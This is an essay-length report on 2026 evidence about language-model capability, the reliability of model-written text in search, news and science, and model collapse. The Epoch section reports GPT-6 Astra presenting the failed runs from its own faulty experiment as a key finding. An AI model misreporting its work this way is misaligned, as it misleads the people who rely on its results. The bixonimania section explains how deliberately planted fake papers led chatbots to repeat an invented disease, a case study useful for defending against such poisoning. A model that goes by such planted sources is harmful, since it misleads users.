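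Nguyen and Fithian raise a more basic problem. Equal increases in the horizon may not represent equal increases in ability. They estimated from the data how hard tasks of each length are for models, instead of assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes were all about equally hard. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with a much smaller improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute the exponential growth, but they warn that difficulty may level off again, or rise unusually steeply, among tasks longer than the current ones. The current doubling time implies a horizon of 270 hours by November 2027, but if difficulty does either, we couldn't infer from that projection how much better the models would be.

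METR warns that a 27-hour horizon does not mean a model can do any 27-hour job. Its horizons mainly cover software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and it expects the horizons for other kinds of work to differ by several orders of magnitude. The tasks also come with complete instructions and a clear test of success, while most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that they scored much lower when people judged the whole result than when automatic tests did.

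The human times also come from people who are new to the project. For example, a contractor might need a day to change how a hospital's booking system handles cancellations, mostly because she has to learn the system, while the engineer who maintains it could make the same change in a morning. A model that can do the contractor's day of work may therefore save the hospital only a morning of the engineer's time.

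### Tasks that need judgment

The November update includes some tasks that no program can score. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

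These results support Marcus's suspicion that Astra would do best where a computer can check the answer. One likely cause is that developers can't easily train a model to choose good research topics when nobody will know for a year whether a choice was good.

The gap is not constant, though. METR rated the test designs that models produced a year earlier "clearly below the bar" and those of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". Kinniment and colleagues also report improvement on tasks that are hard to score. METR's Matt Putz expects trends in this area to remain difficult to establish. Programs can grade thousands of repairs overnight, but a researcher may need an hour to decide whether one proposed test is good.

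### Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own work

To get realistic tasks, Epoch AI used its own staff's work. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks that its staff do, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Each task had a rubric listing what Epoch expects from an employee's work, and a model's score was the share of the list that its output satisfied. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest average score, 65%, as Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch*.

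Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. On one task, analyzing a data center, two Claude models reached the level Epoch expects of a contractor.

When the rubric is long, a model that averages 82% is likely to complete no task in full. If a task has ten requirements and a model has an independent 82% chance of meeting each one, it has only a 14% chance of meeting all ten. Hong and colleagues warn that a score of 65% doesn't mean a task is 65% automated, because the remaining requirements may be the hardest and somebody still has to find and fix the mistakes.

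Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the 17-point gap between them here suggests that at least one ability that matters at work is mostly missed by the benchmarks in the index. This supports researchers who would rather describe abilities separately than rank models on a single scale. The evidence is only moderate, because there are about a dozen tasks, and very different results on two or three could produce the whole gap.

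Hong found several recurring faults in how models handled the research tasks. Models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This could make the other faults harder to fix, since a model that can't recognize better work won't gain much from reviewing its own.

Such faults can ruin a project. In an example from October, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their text limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. It had the technical skill to run the experiment but didn't treat the blank results as a likely sign of a faulty setup, as a careful researcher would have.

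Epoch's scores also understate progress in one respect. Epoch dropped a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that models can do well, its average score will stay low even as models do more of the work.

The study is evidence against the claim that these models meet the charter's definition of AGI, at least for this employer. It is weaker evidence against Chen and colleagues' view, because most people would also fall short of Epoch's standard in graphic design and data-center analysis, and nobody concludes from this that they lack general intelligence. The models' faults fit the view that models have some parts of general intelligence and lack others.

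### Research tasks inside OpenAI

Epoch chose its tasks for a test, but OpenAI has records of the tasks its researchers actually give to agents. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users.

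These figures describe real work, but they depend on which tasks the researchers choose to give agents. As agents improve, people tend to give them harder tasks, which would hide some of the progress. If researchers instead learn which tasks suit agents and do the rest themselves, the success rate will rise even if the models don't change.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) uses data like these to argue that projections from METR's chart greatly exaggerate what models can do at work. He finds that, for the same models at 80% reliability, the projected horizon is 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as the one in Google's. His figures imply an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes at OpenAI.

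Naam is right that a manager shouldn't plan around METR's numbers, but the ratio of 33 probably exaggerates the difference in ability. Some of his critics suggested that some tasks may be impossible, for example because the agent can't access a file it needs. Such tasks lower the 80% horizon much more than the 50% horizon. Suppose we take a set of tasks described by GPT-5's curve and replace 15% of them, at every length, with impossible ones. To succeed on half of all the tasks, the model must complete 59% of the possible ones, so its 50% horizon falls from 137 minutes to 88. To succeed on 80% of all the tasks, it must complete 94% of the possible ones, so its 80% horizon falls from 25 minutes to less than 5.

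OpenAI's own numbers fit this explanation. The agent fails one in five 12-minute tasks but still completes nearly half of those that take two to four hours, so it must often fail for reasons that have little to do with length. Missing access and vague instructions are two possible reasons. Both are normal in an office, where people deal with them by asking a colleague. An agent that could recognize when to ask might succeed much more often without being any better at research.

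### Tests that use office software

Several benchmarks try to make parts of office work repeatable. OSWorld 2.0 asks an agent to operate ordinary computer programs through their screens, as a person would. GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6%, taking about 40 minutes per task in OpenAI's simulations, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. (These are the agents' own times, not human times like METR's.)

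Astra scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of long professional tasks from many industries, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests how well agents carry out business processes across several applications. For example, an agent might have to find a customer's complaint in an email, check the refund policy, update the sales record and tell the right colleague. One wrong record can spoil the result even if every other step is correct.

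The designers of each test decide how hard to make it, so the order of the three scores doesn't prove that business processes are harder for models than operating a screen. But Astra also solved nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest problems, and it would be strange for a person who could do that to fail more than half of a set of office procedures, as Astra did. This contrast supports Mitchell's warning against inferring one ability from another.

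### Learning that lasts from one job to the next

Models' remaining weaknesses have become harder to describe. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, defines AGI as AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people can do with a computer, and calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI. He says the remaining weaknesses are no longer simple errors or hallucinations. The studies above suggest that models still have trouble judging the quality of work and questioning suspicious results. Many researchers, including Hassabis, also think models need continual learning, the ability to keep improving from experience after training ends.

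Most jobs depend on the ability to retain what one learns. A new bookkeeper at a building firm might need two days to close the accounts in her first month. By the sixth month she needs half a day, because she has learned that one supplier always sends its invoices late and that the owner wants equipment rentals listed separately. A model with fixed weights, however capable, starts every month like a new employee. GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage, so without outside help it can't use anything in February that it learned in January.

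External memory, such as notes saved to files, solves the late-supplier problem, because one sentence can hold everything the agent needs to know. If the files count as part of the system, as Burnell and colleagues would allow, the system has learned something even though the model's weights haven't changed.

People who say that models lack continual learning can accept this and still argue that notes don't capture everything. A skilled editor can write down the house rules on commas, but not everything that tells her a paragraph is dull. For example, in its design task, Epoch gave Fable 5.1 many examples of its graphics, but the model still produced a cluttered chart. Better storage wouldn't have helped, because the model failed to draw the right lesson from examples it already had.

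A developer could instead update the weights after each job. This might teach a model things that are hard to put into words, but training a network on new material can damage what it learned earlier, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The developer would also have to keep one customer's secrets out of the model that other customers use.

Employers mostly care whether an agent's work improves with experience, and researchers could measure that without deciding where the memory is. They could give an agent twenty consecutive jobs for the same client, each with new details, and let it keep its notes. A second copy would do the same jobs but have its notes erased after each one. If only the first copy made fewer mistakes by the twentieth job, the system would be learning from experience. If both copies made the same mistakes throughout, the agent would be unable to use its notes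 to improve.

The result would matter most to people who share Chollet's view, since learning a job efficiently is close to what he means by intelligence. Chen and colleagues could accept either outcome, because they judge a system by what it can do, not how quickly it learned. But if the first copy never improved, they would have to explain why a system that repeats beginner's mistakes for years has the same breadth as a person who learns from them.

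### The Marcus–Brundage bet

Marcus and Brundage's bet, which requires AI to do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, covers many of the same abilities. Two of the tasks are to follow a new film and read a new novel, then answer questions about the characters and their motives. Three more are to write short biographies without invented facts, persuasive legal briefs without invented cases, and more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from an ordinary description. Another two are to learn almost any new video game within hours and to turn arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. The last three are to produce a Pulitzer-caliber book, an Oscar-caliber screenplay and a Nobel-caliber discovery, all with little or no human help.

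Marcus knew of no task in the bet that AI had completed by September 2026. AI is probably closest to completing the task of converting proofs into formal versions, given the formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis. But the bet requires converting "arbitrary" proofs, and some of the results in OpenAI's October collection had no formal version. Astra's success on ARC-AGI-3 is progress toward the video-game task, though the games in ARC-AGI-3 are small and turn-based.

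A long time horizon isn't enough for Brundage to win the bet. On the programming task, a model might well write 10,000 lines in one attempt, since METR's longer tasks resemble that kind of job. But the bet requires reliably bug-free code, and a model with a 27-hour horizon can still fail half the time on tasks of that length. Models already write fluent drafts of biographies and legal briefs, so for those tasks the judges will mainly have to decide whether the models can avoid making things up.

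The discovery task could cause the most argument. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is as important as many discoveries that have won a Nobel Prize, but there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, and Alpöge helped to choose the approach. The Unique Games proof might be a better candidate if OpenAI could show that its model needed little help. Even if the judges accepted a proof as a scientific discovery and agreed that AI had completed the tasks on games and formal proofs, Brundage would need five more. Most of the remaining tasks require good writing or an understanding of people.

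## How model outputs enter search, reference works, science and news

People already read a great deal of text written by language models. Some of it is presented as a chatbot's answer, and some appears under a person's name in a journal or a local newspaper. In the debate over general intelligence, people often cite the models' popularity as a sign of intelligence, but a model can be popular without being accurate.

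### Answers above the search results

Google's AI Overviews are probably the most widely read model-written text. A version of Google's Gemini model reads web pages and writes a short answer with links, which Google puts above the ordinary results. How often overviews appear depends on the search. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026 and got an overview for 13.7% overall and 64.7% of those phrased as questions. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, sent Google 3,611 health questions in September, half of them longer than 30 words, and got an overview for 96.4%.

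Google's AI Overviews are usually right on short factual questions. Oumi, a startup that makes software for checking AI output, tested them on 4,326 searches with questions from SimpleQA. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, 85% were correct in October and 91% in February, after Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. But about half of the overviews contained claims that the cited pages didn't support.

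Xu and colleagues split overviews into 98,020 separate claims and found that the cited pages didn't support 11.0% of them. The pages conflicted with 4.1% of the claims and didn't address the rest of the unsupported ones. This problem sounds much smaller than the earlier result, but the two are compatible. If each claim independently has an 11% chance of lacking support, an overview with six claims has about a 50% chance of containing at least one unsupported claim (1 − 0.89⁶).

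The results for health questions are worse. Agnoli and colleagues estimate that the cited page supported 57% of the statements that had a citation. One overview included advice to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, which none of its sources recommended. About 9% of overviews cited no sources, rising to 17.6% for the riskiest questions.

They also had GPT-4.1 grade the overviews against physicians' lists of what a good answer should and shouldn't include. The overviews earned 54.2% of the points for accuracy and 21.6% of those for completeness. Short summaries will always lose points for completeness. A more serious finding is that when physicians had named a particular false or harmful claim to avoid, 22.2% of the overviews made such a claim. Accuracy was unrelated to how well the sources supported the statements, so readers can't tell whether the advice is good by checking the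 citations.

Few readers check the sources behind AI answers. Xu and colleagues cite a randomized experiment in which AI overviews cut clicks on ordinary search results by 38% without making users more satisfied. Only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links, according to *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026).

### Chatbots and the news

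The broadest test of chatbots on news is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC. For it, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. Sourcing was the most common problem (31%), followed by accuracy (20%). When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini presented a line from a satirical radio segment as a serious report and linked to an unrelated video from a British newspaper.

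The study's design may have raised these figures. The prompts told the chatbots to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which most users wouldn't do, and the judges worked for organizations that compete with chatbots for an audience. Among the answers that the BBC rated, the share with significant problems has fallen from 51% to 37% since its first round, an improvement that neither feature explains.

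By February 2026, chatbots were very good at retrieving single facts. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues tested them on 2,100 multiple-choice questions, written over two weeks from same-day BBC stories in six languages (*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, 2026). Gemini 3 Flash got 95.6% right and GPT-5 got 85.0%. In a smaller follow-up, the best systems' accuracy fell by 11% to 13% when they had to answer in their own words. All the models did worst in Hindi, partly because they used English sources that gave different details.

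The models were much less reliable when a question contained a mistake. Suzgun and colleagues changed small facts in questions about real events, and accuracy dropped to between 19% and 70%. The model that accepted the false details most often did so 64% of the time. Yet chatbots did well in a seemingly similar test by NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, which put 30 questions based on Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods to six chatbots and four search engines. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and did better than the search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse.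 A likely reason the two tests differ is that well-known propaganda soon attracts fact-checks, which a chatbot can find, but nobody publishes a correction of a detail that a researcher has just altered.

Some alarming figures combine several kinds of fault. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench*, an audit of 12,542 answers from four chatbots, found a material flaw in 90% of answers about the US midterm elections. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of these answers contained a factual error. More than half of the election answers therefore failed only because of political slant or poor choice of sources, which are harder to judge objectively. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports more favorable results from ten weeks of daily tests with British questions. Many answers were accurate, but some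 chatbots presented outdated figures as current, or rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere.

### Detecting model-written text with classifiers

Chatbot answers are easy to identify, but model-written text on an ordinary web page usually has no label. One way to find it is with a classifier, a program that scores how likely a text is to have been written by a model. Some classifiers learn from labeled examples of human and model writing. Others measure how predictable the words are to a language model, since models tend to use more predictable words than people do.

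In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) report error rates for their main classifier of model-written text, an open model from the company Pangram. It caught 72% of the fully model-written English texts in a standard benchmark but only 36% of those in other languages. They also ran it on web pages from before 2022, when almost nobody published model-written text. It wrongly flagged 4.5% of pages in English and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language.

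Researchers can correct for such errors. If *s* is the share of model-written pages that the classifier catches and *e* is the share of human pages that it wrongly flags, then the true share *p* follows from the flagged share *f*:

f = s·p + e·(1 − p), so p = (f − e) / (s − e)

If the classifier flags 20% of a set of English pages, the true share of model-written pages at the rates above is (0.20 − 0.045)/(0.72 − 0.045), or about 23%. If it flags 30% of a set of mixed-language pages and catches model-written text at the same rate, the true share is only about 3%.

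Visokay and colleagues used a more detailed version of this correction on 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They estimate that the share of pages containing text written or edited by a model rose from almost none before 2022 to 24% in August 2026. The share was 29.5% on .com addresses but about 6% on government and university ones. It was also lower on the sites that other important sites link to most (11.6%) than on the least connected ones (27.5%), such as those of small businesses. People visit the well-connected sites more, so model-written text probably makes up less than 24% of what they read on the web.

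These figures cover every page in the archive, old and new. The marketing firm Graphite looked only at newly published English-language articles and found that the AI-generated share leveled off in 2025 at around half. The share is much lower in newspapers. An audit by Russell and colleagues, which Visokay and colleagues cite, covered 186,000 articles that 1,500 American newspapers published in summer 2025. About 9% showed signs of AI use, mostly in small local papers.

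A classifier that gives a good estimate for millions of pages can still wrongly flag an individual author's work. If 58 of 1,000 government pages contain model-written text, a classifier with the English error rates above correctly flags about 42 of them and wrongly flags about 42 of the other pages, so about half of its flags are wrong. Commercial classifiers wrongly flag far fewer pages. Pangram's paid version flagged two of 20,100 pages from before 2022. But their results can still be disputed. In October 2026, the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review because a commercial classifier had flagged nearly all of it. The author denies using AI.

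### Wikipedia and Grokipedia

Reference works matter more than their share of the web suggests, because chatbots rely on them. In the BBC news test, chatbots cited English Wikipedia more than any other source, according to Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*.

Creston Brooks and colleagues estimated in 2024 that about 5% of new English Wikipedia articles contained substantial model-written text, using classifiers set to flag only 1% of articles from before ChatGPT. In August 2025, Wikipedia's editors adopted a rule that lets administrators delete a page without discussion if it shows clear signs of unreviewed model writing, such as references that don't exist. The rule depends on having enough volunteers to notice such pages. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that AI Overviews reduced traffic to English Wikipedia articles by about 15%, and a site with fewer readers may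 also attract fewer editors.

The Grok model, rather than volunteers, produces the articles in Grokipedia, which Elon Musk's company xAI launched in October 2025. Many of the first 885,000 or so articles closely followed Wikipedia. Other companies' models then began to use Grokipedia. In January 2026, The Guardian reported that GPT-5.2 had cited it nine times while answering more than a dozen questions. A reader who sees such a citation may think the chatbot has checked its answer against a human source, when another model produced that source.

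### Counting telltale words in scientific papers

Dmitry Kobak and colleagues developed a method for detecting language model use in scientific papers without classifying individual texts. Because models overuse certain words, the researchers measured how often each word appeared in biomedical abstracts before ChatGPT, projected the trend forward, and compared the projection with actual use.

Suppose a word would appear in 1% of abstracts if the trend continued, but it appears in 4%. Models must then have affected at least 3% of abstracts. The true share is probably higher, because a model can edit an abstract without adding that word. If the word appears in only a fifth of the abstracts that models write or edit, then models wrote or edited about 16% of all abstracts.

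*Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026), a follow-up by the same group, improves on the simple subtraction. Let *h* be the expected share of abstracts with the word, *q* the actual share and *b* the share that a model affected. Even if every affected abstract contains the word, q can't be more than b + (1 − b)h. Therefore:

b ≥ (q − h) / (1 − h)

In December 2025, the word "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts, compared with the 33% predicted from the earlier trend. The difference implies that at least 17% of abstracts were written with a model's help. Dividing by the 67% of abstracts expected to lack the word raises that minimum to 25%. For a word that rises from 1% to 4%, the same division hardly changes the minimum. Kobak and colleagues combined many words and estimated a minimum of 13.5% for 2024. The follow-up concludes that most biomedical publications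 now show signs of model-assisted writing.

This method has no false-alarm rate for single papers because it does not identify which papers used a model. Its errors come from its assumptions. For example, researchers may start using a word themselves after reading it in model-written text. For such reasons, *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) calls the result a conditional lower bound and does not equate unusual wording in an abstract with processing by a model.

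The words that models and authors use also change over time. *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026) tracks 80 words in abstracts from the publisher MDPI. "Crucial" rose from 3.3% of abstracts in 2021 to 9.9% in 2024, then fell to 7.9% in 2025, while "enhance" kept rising to 11.6%. Tracking only "crucial" would therefore suggest that the use of models had declined. About a quarter of the abstracts containing "enhance" would probably have included it even without language models.

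### Peer reviews

Scientists also use models to review one another's papers. *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews* (2026) trained a classifier on reviews from 2021 and applied it to later ones. The classifier labeled as AI-generated about 20% of the 2025 reviews at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, and 12% of those at the journal *Nature Communications*, according to a comparison in *Are we still able to recognize pearls?* (2026). It was right about all 560 reviews in its two training sets, but that doesn't measure how often it is wrong about new reviews.

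The figure depends heavily on the classifier. On reviews for ICLR 2026, *Sem-Detect* (2026) compared two of them:

| | EditLens | Sem-Detect |
|---|---|---|
| Fully AI-generated | 24% | 5% |
| Written by a person, refined by a model | 32% | 61% |
| Human | 44% | 34% |

The two estimates roughly agree that models had some part in more than half of the reviews (56% and 66%), but they differ on how much the models did. That difference matters to an author because a reviewer who pastes the whole paper into a chatbot and submits the result may not have read it, while one who only asks the chatbot to fix the grammar has.

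Some outside evidence supports Pangram's EditLens. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) found 58 cases in which authors at ICLR 2026 accused a reviewer of using AI, and Pangram's classifier had labeled 50 of those reviews as fully AI-generated. But authors complain about reviews that look machine-written, so these cases provide little evidence of the classifier's accuracy on reviews that don't.

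### References that don't exist

It is easier to prove that a reference is invented than that a passage's style comes from a model, because anyone can search for the cited work. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) checked every paper from three major language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. Nearly 300 papers cited at least one work that doesn't exist, and half of those were from EMNLP 2025, the most recent conference.

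In computing education, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found three invented references in the 2025 proceedings of the field's main conference and 17 in the 2026 proceedings. The researchers checked 464 suspicious references by hand and counted only the clearest cases. One had a real title and venue, but every author was wrong. Such references remain rare, but each suggests that nobody checked the source before citing it. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) cites the case of a University of Hong Kong professor who stepped down as associate dean after a scandal over AI-generated references.

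Courts also receive filings that cite material invented by language models. In 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited six cases ChatGPT had made up. A database of court decisions about AI-invented material, kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin, had more than 500 entries by the end of 2025. Opposing lawyers have a strong incentive to look up each cited case, so courts probably catch a larger share of inventions than journals do.

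### How an invented disease reached the scientific literature

False claims can also travel in the other direction, from a web page into a model's answers. In early 2024, the medical researcher Almira Osmanovic Thunström and her team at the University of Gothenburg invented an eye condition called bixonimania, supposedly caused by screens. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* describes the results.

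The team published two blog posts and two preprints (papers that no journal has reviewed) and made the hoax obvious. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", the acknowledgments thanked colleagues at the Starship Enterprise, and one paper included the sentence "This entire paper is made up". By April, Microsoft's Copilot was calling the fake disease, bixonimania, an intriguing and relatively rare condition, and Gemini was attributing it to blue light. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms fit. Some of these answers came up when people asked about discolored eyelids without mentioning the disease. Scientists then cited the fake preprints in their own papers, evidently without reading them. They may have got the references from a chatbot or from somewhere else.

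Planted pages can influence a model if a developer includes them in the training text or if a chatbot finds them in a web search while answering a question. Both routes work best for a newly invented term, such as bixonimania, because no other pages contradict the planted ones. A false claim about aspirin would appear alongside thousands of accurate pages.

Better reading ability doesn't protect a model against this. Suzgun and colleagues found that chatbots almost always extracted the right answer once they had found the right article, and that retrieval failures caused more than 70% of errors. A chatbot that reports its sources this faithfully will also repeat a false one, unless it recognizes that the source is unreliable. Any human reader would have recognized that the bixonimania papers were unreliable. Each citation in a real journal makes the problem harder to spot, because the next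 model or scientist finds the disease in a more reputable source.

### What users come to believe

Chatbots can also weaken false beliefs. In 2024, Thomas Costello and colleagues had more than 2,000 Americans talk with GPT-4 Turbo about a conspiracy theory they believed. The model answered each person's reasons with specific evidence. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Human experts could do this too, but few will spend hours discussing a stranger's theory.

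Models can also make people believe false things. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, which Suzgun and colleagues cite, models shifted people's political attitudes mainly by supplying a lot of information, and the methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate. Such errors do more harm when people trust the models, and BBC research that the EBU report cites found that just over a third of British adults completely trust AI to summarize information accurately.

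The evidence is mixed on whether models help people who can't easily see an expert. OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, studied nearly 40,000 patient visits in 2025. Clinicians whose software included a model that warned them of possible mistakes made 16% fewer diagnostic errors than those without it. But models helped less when Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave them directly to the public. They asked about 1,300 people to work out what was wrong in a medical scenario. On their own, the models identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People who used the same models did so in fewer than 35%, no better than people who used whatever they normally would. Users often left out important details or didn't pick the right suggestion from the model's reply. The models in that study are now old, and newer ones may ask better questions. The help may have worked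 in Nairobi because clinicians already know which details matter.

### Whether popularity is evidence of intelligence

ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users by October 2025, and they ask about everything from tax to rashes. So many people would be unlikely to keep coming back with such varied questions if the answers were no good, so this is reasonable evidence that the models are useful. Someone who thinks of general intelligence as breadth could also cite it as evidence of general intelligence, but it is much weaker evidence of that, because a search engine also gets questions about every subject from billions of people, and few would call it intelligent.

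The most widely used model is not necessarily the best. GPT-5 was the least accurate of the leading models in the BBC news test, although ChatGPT was by far the most widely used chatbot. In *Can you trust AI?*, a test by the British consumer group Which?, ChatGPT had the second-lowest score, though almost half of the AI users surveyed used it. People choose a product partly because it is free, familiar or already on their phone. Google shows AI Overviews by default, so people see them without choosing to.

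The products are also useful partly because they can search the web. Chatbots that scored between 89% and 97% on Suzgun and colleagues' news questions scored between 51% and 61% with search turned off. The drop means that users' satisfaction with an answer is partly due to the journalists who reported the story. It isn't a sign of low intelligence, since nobody can know this morning's news without looking it up.

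Users are also poor judges of the answers they need most. A cook can tell whether a recipe worked, but a parent who is told to keep a child awake after a bump on the head will probably see the child recover and conclude that the advice was good, even if the child would have recovered without it.

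## What happens when model outputs return to training data and tests

Developers take much of their training text from the public web, where about a quarter of pages now contain text that a model wrote or edited. New models therefore train on some of the output of earlier ones. Model outputs can also reach tests, because people publish questions and solutions online and many agents can search the web during a test. Both routes affect the evidence for every sense of "general intelligence".

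### How model collapse works

The best-known warning about this loop is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024). It defines model collapse as a process in which each generation's outputs pollute the next generation's training data, so that later models get reality wrong. Models lose rare cases in the early stage, and by the late stage their outputs vary much less than the original data and may hardly resemble that data.

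Suppose one sentence in 1,000 contains the word "gloaming". A model learns this frequency exactly and writes 1,000 sentences, which are the only training text for the next model. The chance that none of them contains "gloaming" is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If none does, the next model can't learn the word or pass it on. A word that survives one round can still disappear in a later one, though a common word such as "evening" is much less likely to.

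The spread of a set of numbers shrinks in a similar way. Take a very simple model that learns people's heights:

1. It starts with n heights from a bell curve with variance σ².
2. It calculates their mean, then estimates the variance by averaging the squared distances from that mean (the maximum-likelihood estimate).
3. It generates n new heights from a bell curve with the estimated mean and variance.
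4. The next model repeats the process using only the new heights.

A sample is always a little closer to its own mean than to the true one, so the estimated variance is too low on average, by a factor of 1 − 1/n. After k rounds, the expected variance is:

σ² × (1 − 1/n)^k

With ten heights per round, 35% of the variance is left after ten rounds and 0.5% after fifty. With 1,000 heights per round, 95% is left after fifty, so larger samples slow the loss a lot.

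Multiplying each estimate by n/(n − 1) corrects this bias, but Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance still eventually shrinks to zero. This happens because random errors multiply. If the variance rises by half in one round and falls by half in the next, it ends at 1.5 × 0.5 = 75% of its starting value.

Researchers tested what happens when language models train on the output of earlier models, using OPT-125m, a small model from Meta. They trained it further on Wikipedia articles, had it write a dataset of the same size, trained the next generation on that dataset, and so on. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. The first model scored 34. Later generations trained without any of the original text did 20 to 28 points worse. The ninth generation responded to a prompt about medieval church towers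 with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original text, performance got only slightly worse.

### What happens when developers keep real data

Developers can keep their human writing when they train on synthetic data (data that a model generated). *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) argues that collapse doesn't happen if developers add synthetic data to the real data instead of replacing the real data with it.

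Estimating average height shows why. If each generation uses only the latest sample, every round adds an equally large error, and the total grows without limit. If each generation keeps all the earlier samples, the new one is half the data in the second round, a third in the third, and so on. Its error counts for less each time. Compared with the expected squared error of the first estimate, the total is:

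1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6, or about 1.64

The expected squared error therefore never rises by more than 64%, no matter how many generations follow. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) extends this limit to a wider family of statistical models. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) points out that the share of real data can even fall toward zero, provided developers keep the original data.

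*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion: collapse generally persists in mixed data unless the synthetic share shrinks toward zero. But it compares each mixture with the same total amount of real data, so in its setting synthetic data replaces real data. Both results can be right, because keeping the real data stops errors from growing without limit, but the model may still be worse than one trained on more real data. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) adds that accumulating data protects well-behaved statistical models, while some others collapse severely even when data accumulates.

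Developers now use synthetic text on purpose. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) used small models to rewrite web pages as tutorials, tables, lists of questions and answers, or mathematics problems. They then trained new models on different mixtures and averaged their scores on 12 benchmarks. Models trained on the best ordinary web text scored 13.8, compared with 12.3 for tutorials alone and 14.3 for an equal mix of tutorials and web text. In a separate test, mixtures with 10% to 90% synthetic text outperformed the web text alone, and the best had 60% to 80%.

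This is good evidence that a large share of synthetic text does no harm in a single round. It is weaker evidence about many rounds, and the rewritten pages still took their facts from the web. Some of the gain may also come from training text that resembles the test questions, since the models trained on synthetic text did worse on some tests of everyday common sense.

When Niklaus and colleagues had language models write mathematics problems as training data, variety mattered more than following instructions. Qwen 3 always supplied both a problem and a solution, but 7,619 of its 10,000 outputs began with the same word, "Problem:". SmolLM2 gave complete solutions only 68% of the time, yet models trained on its more varied text performed better.

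Developers can also filter synthetic text, for instance by keeping only solutions that reach the correct answer, which adds information the model didn't reliably have. This works for algebra, where answers can be checked, but not for the history of a village. For ordinary web pages, *Context Collapse* (2026) lists filtering by origin as one remedy, but this requires detecting model-written text. With the English error rates that Visokay and colleagues report for their main classifier, removing every flagged page would only reduce a 24% share of model-written pages to about 8%.

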